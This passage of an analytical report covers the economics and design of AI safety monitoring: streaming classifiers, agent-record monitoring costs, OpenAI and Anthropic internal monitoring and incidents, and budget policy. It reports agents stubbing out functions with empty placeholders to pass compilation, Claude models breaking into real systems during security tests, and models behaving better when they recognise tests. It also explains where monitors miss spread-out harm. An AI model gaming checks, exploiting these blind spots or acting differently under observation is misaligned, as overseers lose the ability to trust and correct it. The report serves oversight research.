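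| Monitor | Harmful answers caught within two sentences | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream, which checks every token | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, with instructions but no special training | 66.3% | 17.8% |

Training on partial answers seems to explain much of SentGuard's lead. On one test set, the version trained only on complete answers caught 61% of harmful answers within two sentences, and the final version caught 89%. But Yu and colleagues give no false alarm rates for this comparison, so the gain may partly come from flagging all answers more readily, including harmless ones. They also built one of the five test sets in the same way as their training data, which probably favors SentGuard on that set.

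A rate of 7.4% would be far too high for a public chatbot. Anthropic's newest classifiers flagged 0.05% of ordinary queries. The figures aren't directly comparable, because harmless answers about sensitive subjects are much more common in the safety tests than in ordinary traffic. Still, SentGuard would probably need a higher threshold, or a second stage to confirm its alarms, before a company could let it stop answers.

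Checking after every token can worsen false alarms because the monitor may react to single words. *NExT-Guard* (2026) reports that even Qwen3Guard, a widely used monitor, sometimes responds to isolated keywords instead of the context. Twitch's AutoMod had a similar weakness. The training labels are part of the problem, since deciding at which token an answer becomes harmful is expensive and subjective. ADTGuard starts with one label for the whole answer and gradually estimates where the harm begins.

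### Predicting harm before it appears

An ordinary streaming monitor tries to detect when the text has become harmful. Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard to predict whether the text will become harmful. Their example is the opening "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no instructions yet but will probably continue with some. *FreoStream* (2026) describes another monitor designed to look ahead, because a streaming monitor doesn't have access to the part of the answer that the model hasn't written yet.

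To train StreamGuard, the researchers took the beginnings of answers and had four language models write four continuations of each. An existing monitor gave every completed answer a harm score between 0 and 1. StreamGuard then learned to predict the average:

Predicted harm = sum of the scores ÷ number of continuations

If 12 of the 16 continuations score 1 and the other 4 score 0, the target is 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low target even if the original answer was harmful, because most continuations of it are harmless.

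The continuations are needed only during training, so StreamGuard computes just one quick score per token when it is in use. Labeling every position in a 160-token training answer would take 2,560 continuations. Labeling about one in eight positions would take about 320, and worked nearly as well.

Kavumba and colleagues tested the largest versions of StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream, which reacts to harm that has already appeared, on 813 harmful answers. StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the answers by the end of the first harmful sentence, and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 89.9%. StreamGuard missed 4.9% entirely and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 7.9%, a difference of about 24 answers. On a separate set of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, their false alarm rates were 4.5% and 4.6%.

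Prediction therefore helped StreamGuard catch more harmful answers, but the test doesn't show that StreamGuard caught them sooner. Of the harmful answers each monitor caught, StreamGuard caught about 97% on time and Qwen3Guard about 98%. The measure is too coarse to show which monitor was faster, because a flag on the first word of a harmful sentence counts the same as a flag on the last.

The benefit is also less certain than the headline comparison suggests. StreamGuard's middle-sized version caught slightly more on time than its counterpart (92.4% against 91.0%) but raised more false alarms (6.0% against 4.9%). The two families also differ in their underlying models and training data, so prediction may not account for the whole difference.

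Being more cautious has a similar effect. Trained on the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average, StreamGuard flagged 95.1% on time but raised false alarms on 6.8% of harmless answers. Some false alarms may be unavoidable with this method, because if 75% of likely continuations are harmful, stopping the answer there will sometimes block one that would have been harmless.

Neither paper is a good test of harm that appears late in a long answer. The harm was in the first sentence in 91% of Kavumba and colleagues' harmful examples. Yu and colleagues' measure counts from the start of the answer, and two of their short sentences come to about 15 words. A monitor that flags an answer so early is probably responding to the user's question and the model's willingness to help, because the model has had little room to give usable instructions. An answer that begins harmlessly and turns dangerous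 after several pages would be a much harder case.

### The choice on Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and offers customers the same two filtering modes as AWS. The default holds each portion of text until the filter approves it, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. The Asynchronous Filter, which Microsoft announced in 2023, lets users see each token immediately.

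Microsoft recommends the default for uses such as public chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the faster option for internal programming tools and creative writing, but only if the customer's application can remove text it has already shown. This choice resembles the dispute over delaying live broadcasts, except that the delay for text is usually too short to disrupt a conversation.

With the faster option, Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the forbidden text, or roughly 250 tokens. That is enough for a short recipe or a verse of copyrighted lyrics. At 50 tokens a second, this much text would take five seconds to appear, so a user could read part of it before the warning. At 1,000 tokens a second, it would take a quarter of a second. If the filter kept pace, the application could remove the text before anyone had read much of it, though a program receiving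 the text could already have acted on it.

The service also reports how far into the text the filter has checked. A developer could hide all text beyond that point, but that would bring back the delay that the faster option is meant to avoid. Customers also take on some legal risk, because Microsoft's promise to protect them from copyright claims may not cover material that the filter flags after release.

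Some developers choose the faster option simply because the default feels slow. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, addresses complaints that text from Azure arrives slowly and in large pieces. The solution it gives, reported by users, is to switch the filter from the default to asynchronous. Developers might instead reduce the delay by checking smaller portions or using a faster filter, which would keep unchecked text from reaching users.

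Even by default, the service completes a request without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. This keeps customers' applications running during a fault, but an overloaded filter could let harmful answers through. The service attaches an error message to an unfiltered answer, so developers can check for the message and withhold the text.

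## Reading the work of AI agents

A monitor can usually read a chatbot's answer in one pass. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task by running commands and editing files, can leave a record of a million tokens. A monitor that keeps rereading that record may read 50 times its length in total. OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor their own coding agents, mostly after the fact, and outside reviewers have found weaknesses at both companies. In one large programming project, the agents wrote code far too fast for anyone to read, and automatic tests did much of the checking instead.

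### What a monitor has to read

An agent's record contains its reasoning, its commands, its edits and everything the computer sends back, such as the contents of files and error messages. Harm may be visible only across many steps. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a folder, compresses the folder an hour later and eventually uploads it to an outside server. Each step is routine in many programming jobs, so a monitor has to connect all three to recognize a theft.

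Companies also run many agents at once. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project that ran about 64 copies of Claude at the same time. During one run, an agent set aside all the unfinished changes in the files it shared with other agents. Another agent put them back, and then a further command discarded them. Programmers use all these commands regularly, so a monitor that read each agent's record separately could easily have approved every one.

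### Why long records cost so much

Suppose a monitor checks an agent after every 10,000 tokens and rereads the whole record each time. The first check covers 10,000 tokens, the second 20,000 and the hundredth a million. For a record of N tokens with a check every k tokens:

Tokens read = N × (N/k + 1) ÷ 2

Monitoring a million-token task means reading 1,000,000 × 101 ÷ 2 = 50.5 million tokens. Ten tasks of 100,000 tokens produce the same amount of text but require reading only 5.5 million. Doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the reading, so a developer's monitoring bill can rise ninefold with no increase in output because its agents take on longer tasks.

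The table compares ways to reduce this. It states all costs in new input tokens, assuming that a stored token costs a tenth as much as a new one and an output token five times as much.

| Method | Cost for 1 million tokens | Cost for 10 million tokens | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread everything every 10,000 tokens | 50.5 million | 5 billion | A detail buried in a very long text |
| The same, using stored computation | 6 million | 510 million | The same |
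| Read new steps and a 2,000-token summary of the rest | 2.2 million | 22 million | Whatever the summary leaves out |
| Read only new steps | 1 million | 10 million | Harm spread over several steps |
| Read only new steps, then everything once at the end | 2 million | 20 million | Spread-out harm, until the task is over |

A monitor can store its computation on text it has already read and process only the new text, without losing any information. This works only while the earlier text stays the same. If the developer switches to a different monitor or changes instructions that come before the record, the monitor has to process the whole record from the beginning.

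Agents also reread their records in the same way. The agents in Sumner's project read 72 billion tokens from storage and 5.9 billion new ones, and wrote 690 million, which is 113 tokens read for each one written. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000. At the price ratios in the table, the same work would have cost about $810,000 without storage.

Summaries save more, but the monitor has to choose what to keep before it sees what the agent does next. An agent may have a good reason to open a file containing a password early on, and the summary may leave the password out. If the agent uses the password half a million tokens later to enter a system unrelated to its task, the monitor sees an ordinary login and can't tell where the agent got it. Writing the summaries also takes compute, nearly half of the total in the example.

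Checking only new steps requires the least reading, but it has the same weakness as a video filter that judges each scene separately. One compromise is to check every new step and also reread the whole record each time it doubles in length. For a million-token task, the rereading comes to about 2.3 million tokens, including a final reread at the end. However, the gaps between rereadings get longer, and the last gap is 360,000 tokens, which is two hours of writing at 50 tokens a second.

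### How OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their own agents

OpenAI ran a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate alert, which went to safety and security staff. Many of those came from employees deliberately testing the monitor. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

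Reviewing so few alerts takes little human work. If there were 30 million sessions, the monitor read about 200,000 a day and raised seven moderate alerts a day. At half an hour each, people would need less than four hours a day to review them. Having the monitor read the sessions costs more. If a session averages 50,000 tokens and the monitor reads it once at $1 per million tokens, the bill is $10,000 a day.

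The low number could mean that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed much of their misbehavior. OpenAI's evidence against the second explanation is that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had reported separately, along with others they had not. This is encouraging, but it tests recall only on incidents a person noticed.

A monitor also can't catch anything in records it never receives. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that OpenAI's monitor covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic before July 21, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the misbehavior in the traffic it reads, and misbehavior is equally common in the traffic it doesn't read. At 75% coverage, it catches 67.5% of all cases. Raising the 90% catch rate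 to 99% would increase that to 74%, while extending coverage to 94% instead would increase it to 85%.

The estimate comes from a three-week exercise by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two also found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this. OpenAI was already expanding the system at the time, so the system's coverage may now be higher.

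Most of a delay can come after the alert, as it did with the Perez Hilton stream on TikTok. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI case in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. An agent writing 50 tokens a second continuously would produce about 500,000 tokens in those 168 minutes. OpenAI may have had a reason to let the run continue, but companies generally need a rule for who may stop an agent and how soon.

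Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. Anthropic found the fourth, which dates from January 2026, only in August. It was in a set of transcripts that the first scan had not covered, so a better classifier would not have helped.

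Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts with a cascade. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude. The search found no further cases of similar or greater severity. If transcripts average 20,000 tokens and a model reads them at $1 per million tokens, reading all of them would cost $9.6 million and reading only the flagged ones would cost $184,000.

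### Which actions can't wait

Checking after the fact is enough for an action that someone can undo. If an agent edits a copy of a program, a monitor can read the changes at any time before they go into use. But the monitor has to approve an action beforehand if the agent is about to send private data to an outsider, make a payment or delete the only copy of a database.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly divides the safeguards on its internal use of Claude into asynchronous monitoring, which examines records later, and blocking measures. These include reviews of code changes, classifiers that can stop an action, and sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. OpenAI's monitor works after the fact, but SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a faster version could eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

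Blocking every action until it has been checked would slow agents down considerably. If a task involves 2,000 commands and each check takes two seconds, checking them all adds 67 minutes. If only 20 of those commands could do lasting damage, checking just those adds 40 seconds, or 20 minutes if a person spends a minute on each. Checking fewer commands also reduces false alarms. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, 86% of harmless tasks would be interrupted at least once when the monitor checks every command, compared with 2% when it checks 20.

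Developers can leave most checks until later when an agent works in a sandbox, because nothing it does there should affect the outside world. But this depends on the sandbox being closed. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Commands that would have been harmless in a simulation then reached other companies' computers. A developer that relies on later review therefore also needs to check automatically, before the agent starts, that the sandbox has no way out.

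### The Bun port: a million lines and one engineer

Sumner's project shows what happens to human review when agents write software at full speed. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. The work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

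Suppose a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. Reading 535,496 lines would take 1,339 hours, or 167 eight-hour days. To finish in 11 such days, one person would have to read about 100 lines a minute. The new code was longer than the old, and the final change added just over a million lines, which 29 reviewers would need the full 11 days to read. At their fastest, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and keeping up with that would take 195 reviewers. The exact reading speed hardly matters, since someone four times as fast would still need 42 days to read the original 535,496 lines.

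Other copies of Claude did the line-by-line reading. Two reviewed each change, with instructions to assume it was wrong. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it. They caught serious memory errors in code that looked plausible. In the stage that fixed compiler errors, one agent in each group of four wrote fixes, two reviewed them and one applied the corrections. If all four used equal compute, reviewing took as much compute as everything else, an overhead of 100%. That is far above the 1% for Anthropic's weapons classifiers, but finding a subtle programming error is much harder than recognizing a dangerous question.

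Automatic tests then checked what the program did, so nobody had to read every line to find out whether it worked. Bun already had a large collection of tests written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On one Linux system, they made about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on all six platforms, and he checked by hand that the tests were really running. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents wrote the first version in about two days. Most of the 11 days therefore went into making it work.

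Sumner read a lot of the code, comparing passages in the two languages, but he spent much of his time watching for repeated mistakes. When he told the agents to make the code compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He changed the reviewers' instructions, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Correcting an instruction can prevent hundreds of errors that would otherwise have to be fixed one at a time.

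By Sumner's count, the tests still missed 19 known regressions, meaning features that worked before the translation and broke afterward. In one, a line of code ran in the debugging version but disappeared from the released version. Nineteen is few for a program this size, about one for every 28,000 original lines, and the new version also fixed 128 old bugs.

Tests are much better at showing that a program does what it should than at showing that it does nothing else. A program could pass all 1.39 million checks and still send its users' files to a stranger if none of them tested for that. After the merge, Sumner's team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and used software that feeds Bun random input to find crashes. People review the resulting fixes.

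Most agent work doesn't come with such thorough tests. Bun's developers had built theirs over several years, and the old program defined the right answer in nearly every case. If a company asks an agent to design a new feature or investigate a fault, somebody has to write the tests first. If the same agent writes them, it may repeat its misunderstanding of the task in them.

### METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring

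Anthropic's staff rely heavily on the company's AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that they were using an unreleased model to write software and generate training data. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misbehaving models from "very low" to "low" because of recent security incidents.

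In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

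The conclusion is reassuring, but the reason for it is worrying, because if limited ability keeps the risk low, each more capable model removes some of that protection. Monitoring then has to make up for the loss while also covering longer records. METR describes its review as "relatively lightweight". Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

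Other researchers also expect monitoring to get harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, about how developers audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents. The institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that the quality of this oversight matters more as models take on longer tasks with less supervision.

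Rein writes that current models still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehavior, and that recent incidents left investigators plenty of evidence in the models' reasoning and in computer logs. He recommends protecting the systems that record this evidence as carefully as any other critical security system, since monitoring depends on the quality of those records.

Test results may be less reliable than these traces. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so a developer that plans its monitoring from test results could underestimate misbehavior. Suppose tests show misbehavior in one task in 100,000, but the real rate is one in 10,000. With 200,000 tasks a day and monitoring that catches 90% of misbehavior, the developer would expect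 to miss one case every five days but would miss two a day.

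## What a monitoring budget buys as output grows

A small monitor that reads every answer once costs less than 1% of what the answers sell for. Having people review its alarms can cost more than ten times as much as the monitor, and their work doesn't get cheaper when computing does. No law or company commitment appears to set a minimum that a developer must spend on either.

### How much text the large services process

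Google regularly reports how many tokens pass through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. Rijo (2026) collects the figures by quarter in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

| Quarter | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 7 billion |
| Q4 2025 | over 10 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 16 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 22 billion |
| Q3 2026 | nearly 32 billion |

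The latest rate is about 46 trillion tokens a day, presumably including both customer input and model output. Having a small monitor read all of it once would cost $3.5 million a day at a current list price of $0.075 per million tokens. China's data regulator put the whole country's use at 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Other American developers publish less. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, but that figure doesn't show how much text they generate. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale gives no token volumes and no revenue or cost per token. They want AI developers to report these figures the way oil producers report barrels and cost per barrel. Without them, outsiders can't work out how much Anthropic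 spends on monitoring per token.

A token total is also a poor guide to revenue. Google's Gemini 4 Neon processed 100 trillion API tokens in about its first two weeks, and it costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to *Gemini 4 Neon Passes 100 Trillion Tokens in Two Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). At those prices, those tokens would bring in $300 million if they were all input and $1.5 billion if they were all output. The price also depends on how much of the input Google has already stored, according to *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (EconoTimes, 2026).

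### The bill for a trillion tokens a month

Suppose a developer's models write a trillion tokens a month and customers pay $10 per million tokens, which brings in $10 million a month. Both numbers are assumptions, but they are not unreasonably high. Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year.

This example uses gpt-oss-safeguard-20b as the monitor, the smaller of the two policy-reading models that OpenAI released for anyone to download. OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a page on a marketplace for renting models, lists it at $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. Reading the developer's whole output once costs $75,000, or 0.75% of revenue.

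An answer often makes sense only alongside the question, the earlier conversation and the written policy, so the monitor has to read those too. If it reads ten tokens in total for each token of output, monitoring costs $750,000, or 7.5% of output revenue. That percentage overstates the burden where customers also pay for the context. If input sells for a fifth of the output price, as it does for Neon, and customers supply nine of the ten tokens, they pay another $18 million, and monitoring costs 2.7% of total revenue. The rest of the example counts only revenue from output.

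The monitor's writing adds to the cost, because this model reasons before it gives a verdict. On OpenRouter, it read 308 million tokens a day and wrote about 43 million. At that ratio, writing adds 56% to the cost of reading, which raises the 0.75% figure to 1.2% and the 7.5% figure to 11.7%.

At an assumed 1,000 tokens of output per exchange, there are a billion exchanges a month. If the monitor flags 0.05% of them, about the rate Anthropic reported for its newest weapons classifiers, people have 500,000 cases to review. At five minutes each, that takes 41,667 hours, or full-time work for about 260 people. At $50,000 a year each, the reviewers cost $1.1 million a month, or 11% of revenue. The monitor itself costs $75,000 a month if it reads only the answers.

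Few companies would send every flagged case to a person, because a stronger model could screen them first for much less money. A stronger model at Neon's prices could read 10,000 tokens for each case and write 500 tokens of explanation for under $20,000 a month in total. If it dismissed nine cases in ten, the developer would need 26 reviewers instead of 260 and save nearly $1 million, which makes this the most valuable spending in the budget. But the model might also dismiss some of the real cases, of which there are at most 1,000 if one exchange in a million is dangerous.

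Reviewers may also have no text to read for some customers. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a service that runs safety checks without storing the content, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). If the text is gone before a person can review it, software has to decide.

### Ten times the output

Suppose output grows tenfold and the price stays the same, so monthly revenue rises to $100 million. The table compares four kinds of monitoring work. In the third row, the growth comes from agents whose tasks lengthen from 100,000 tokens to a million, and a monitor rereads the whole record every 10,000 tokens. The last row is based on 20 specialists who each cost $300,000 a year.

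| Monthly cost | 1 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor reads ten tokens per token of output | $750,000 | $7.5 million | stays at 7.5% |
| People review 0.05% of exchanges | $1.1 million | $11 million | stays at 11% |
| Monitor rereads agents' records | $410,000 | $38 million | rises from 4% to 38% |
| Specialists write policies and train classifiers | $500,000 | $500,000 | falls from 5% to 0.5% |

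A monitoring cost that grows in proportion to output is easy to pay, since revenue grows too, but the growth may still be hard to manage. The developer now needs 2,600 reviewers instead of 260 and has to recruit and train them as fast as output grows. It can keep the original 260 only if the flag rate falls tenfold, to 0.005%. Raising the monitor's threshold would lower the rate immediately, but the monitor would miss more harm. The developer can also employ specialists to make the monitor better at telling harmless text from harmful text. Their cost hardly grows with output, so spending more on them is often the cheapest way to limit the number of reviewers.

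Like rereading, comparing agents or accounts with each other can take work that grows faster than output. If a monitor has to compare every pair to find harm that they cause together, the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of agents or accounts. Sixty-four agents make 2,016 pairs, and 640 make 204,480. A developer can limit comparisons to those that touched the same files or came from the same customer, but then it has to guess in advance which connections matter.

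Measuring the monitor's mistakes is another cost that barely rises with output, because a random sample of dismissed exchanges can stay the same size whether the company has a billion exchanges or ten billion. Checking a million of them, at 10,000 tokens each and $3 per million tokens, costs $30,000. These costs aren't completely fixed, because new models need new probes, new languages need new examples, and a popular service probably attracts more skilled attackers.

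Fixed costs are hardest on small developers. A company with a tenth of the original output earns $1 million a month, and the same 20 specialists would cost half of that. A monitor such as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reads a written policy, can reduce that cost.

### When generation gets cheaper and review doesn't

Prices for generated text can fall quickly. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched the intelligence of GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. *Google's 52x AI Growth* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that Google cut the cost of serving Gemini by 78% while its volume rose sharply.

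For the developer in the example, a fivefold price cut means that $10 million of revenue corresponds to 5 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion, so the same monitoring budget has to cover five times as much text.

| Share of $10 million revenue | 1 trillion tokens at $10 | 5 trillion at $2, monitor's price unchanged | 5 trillion at $2, monitor also five times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, ten tokens read per token of output | 7.5% | 37.5% | 7.5% |
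| Human review | 11% | 54% | 54% |
| Specialists | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Total | 23% | 97% | 67% |

The last column is more realistic than the middle one because a monitor is usually a language model too, so better chips and software also lower its price. The monitor's share would still rise if the cheaper text came from a more capable model and took a more capable monitor to interpret.

The cost of human review does not fall in the same way. Reviewers still need five minutes per case, and there are now 1,300 cases. To bring human review's share back to 11%, the developer must cut the flag rate from 0.05% to 0.01% or let a second model dismiss four cases in five. Each further price cut requires another improvement of the same size. A plan to keep people in every decision depends on the developer's false alarm rate falling as fast as its prices.

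### What "affordable" means

Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, $974 million, or about 8 cents on each dollar of revenue. The cheap monitor, at 0.75% of revenue, would take less than a tenth of that margin, while the thorough one, at 7.5%, would take nearly all of it. In the next quarter Anthropic lost $567 million from operations on revenue of $17.0 billion. By this test, the thorough monitor would have gone from barely affordable to unaffordable in three months, although the danger it guarded against had not changed. A developer can also recover the full 7.5% by raising the example's price from $10 to $10.75.

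Monitoring can also delay answers, and some customers already pay for faster ones. According to 凤凰网, the Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra produces 300 tokens a second, up to eight times as fast as the standard version, and costs six times as much. At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 3 seconds instead of 27. If the standard version costs $10 per million tokens, as in the example, the customer pays an extra 5 cents to save 23 seconds, or about 0.2 cents a second. A monitor that reads ten tokens for each token of that answer costs the developer less than 0.08 cents. If it adds one second, these customers lose more from the wait than the developer spends on computing.

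Most customers don't buy the fast version, so they presumably value a second much less. An agent working overnight may lose nothing from a delay. Under the delay test, the fast service should therefore get more compute for monitoring, for example to run extra copies of the monitor in parallel. At 300 tokens a second, the model is slightly too fast for the sentence-by-sentence monitor described earlier, which can keep up with 278.

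When chips are scarce, monitoring costs more than the price of the computing it uses, because a chip that runs a monitor can't serve a customer. Pichai said in July 2026 that Google was still "supply constrained". Suppose generating the example's $10 million of text takes $5 million of computing. If every chip is busy, a monitor that uses $750,000 of computing displaces $1.5 million of text, so its real cost is 15% of revenue.

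Buying more chips at short notice is expensive. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter it also spent $5 billion on short-term computing, priced well above its long-term contracts. They compare the company to an airline, which pays for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. This can help with monitoring, because chips that are already paid for sit idle at quiet hours. After-the-fact checks can wait for those hours, but a blocking check has to run while customers are using the model, so it competes with them for the same chips.

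The amount of harm avoided is the hardest of these to estimate, but it is the only one that measures what monitoring is worth. Revenue, delay and chips all measure what it costs. A monitor pays for itself when

Chance of the harm × recall × damage > cost

Anthropic's draft of a federal law would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The thorough monitor in the example costs $9 million a year. At 90% recall, it is worth having if the unmonitored model has at least a 1% chance a year of causing $1 billion in damage. With the same recall, a 0.1% chance is enough to justify the $75,000 monitor.

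Nobody knows whether the true chance is 10% or 0.001%. If one company's monitor stops an attacker, the attacker may get the same help from another company's model, and the monitor then prevents less harm than its recall suggests. Most of the damage would fall on people outside the company, so a developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on monitoring.

### A fixed share or spending by risk

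One way around these uncertainties is to fix a percentage in advance. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that AI companies devote 25% of their compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. "Safety" here presumably covers more than monitoring. The percentage comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs at the low end.

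ptd derives the trigger of 205 by comparing the damage from Chernobyl, which it puts at $700 billion, with that from the most harmful AI attack so far, the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which it puts at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the theft scored 169. ptd assumes that the danger doubles with every 5 points, so the 36 points from 169 to 205 make 7.2 doublings, or a factor of about 147. Multiplying $4.8 billion by that factor gives roughly $700 billion.

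ptd calls this scaling heavily simplified, and the result depends on it almost entirely. If danger doubled every 10 points instead, the trigger would be 241. But the case for a fixed share doesn't need the exact number. A company can agree to it before anyone knows which dangers will appear, and an outsider can check it more easily than a risk estimate. If it applied to every developer, a careful company would not lose customers to a careless one. ptd also values it as a precedent for stricter agreements later.

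A fixed share rewards spending, whatever the spending achieves. If a rule had set a minimum for weapons classifiers alone, Anthropic would have broken it by cutting their overhead from about 24% to about 1%, and the easiest way to comply would have been to go back to the wasteful version. Companies could also relabel ordinary work as safety work or choose the denominator that suits them. The difficulty of comparing Anthropic's 1% with OpenAI's 16% shows why the choice of denominator matters.

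Spending more on riskier output avoids this waste. Suppose a tenth of the example's output comes from agents with access to important systems and the rest is ordinary chat. The developer could have the monitor read the chat once, for $67,500, and read 50 tokens for each token of the agents' output, for $375,000. This would cost 4.4% of revenue, compared with 7.5% for reading ten tokens for every token of output, and the agents' output would get five times as much monitoring.

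But the company that pays for the monitoring normally decides which tenth is dangerous. It has a reason to keep the estimate low, and there is little data to prove it wrong about disasters that have never happened. Investors may add to the pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Attackers can also learn which traffic is monitored less and move there.

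Setting a minimum standard for results would answer the main objection to each approach. For example, a regulator could require that monitoring cover 99% of agent traffic and catch 90% of planted test cases, and let the developer find the cheapest way to do it. This would require outside testers with access to the system, and a developer could still tune its monitor to the tests. Even so, paying for good testers seems a better use of money than making every company buy the same amount of computing.

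### What laws and companies have promised

American states have so far regulated disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. These laws require developers to explain their precautions but let them decide how much to spend on them. Disclosure could still affect budgets if it included monitoring costs or coverage, and California is the most likely place for that to start. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that the state's choices in implementing its law will matter for AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

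*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft US Senate bill that would go further by giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models. A duty of care is closer to spending by risk than to spending a fixed share, since reasonable care normally depends on the danger. The draft would also override state AI laws.

The best-known company pledge covered research instead of monitoring. In 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later, it dissolved the team in charge of that work.
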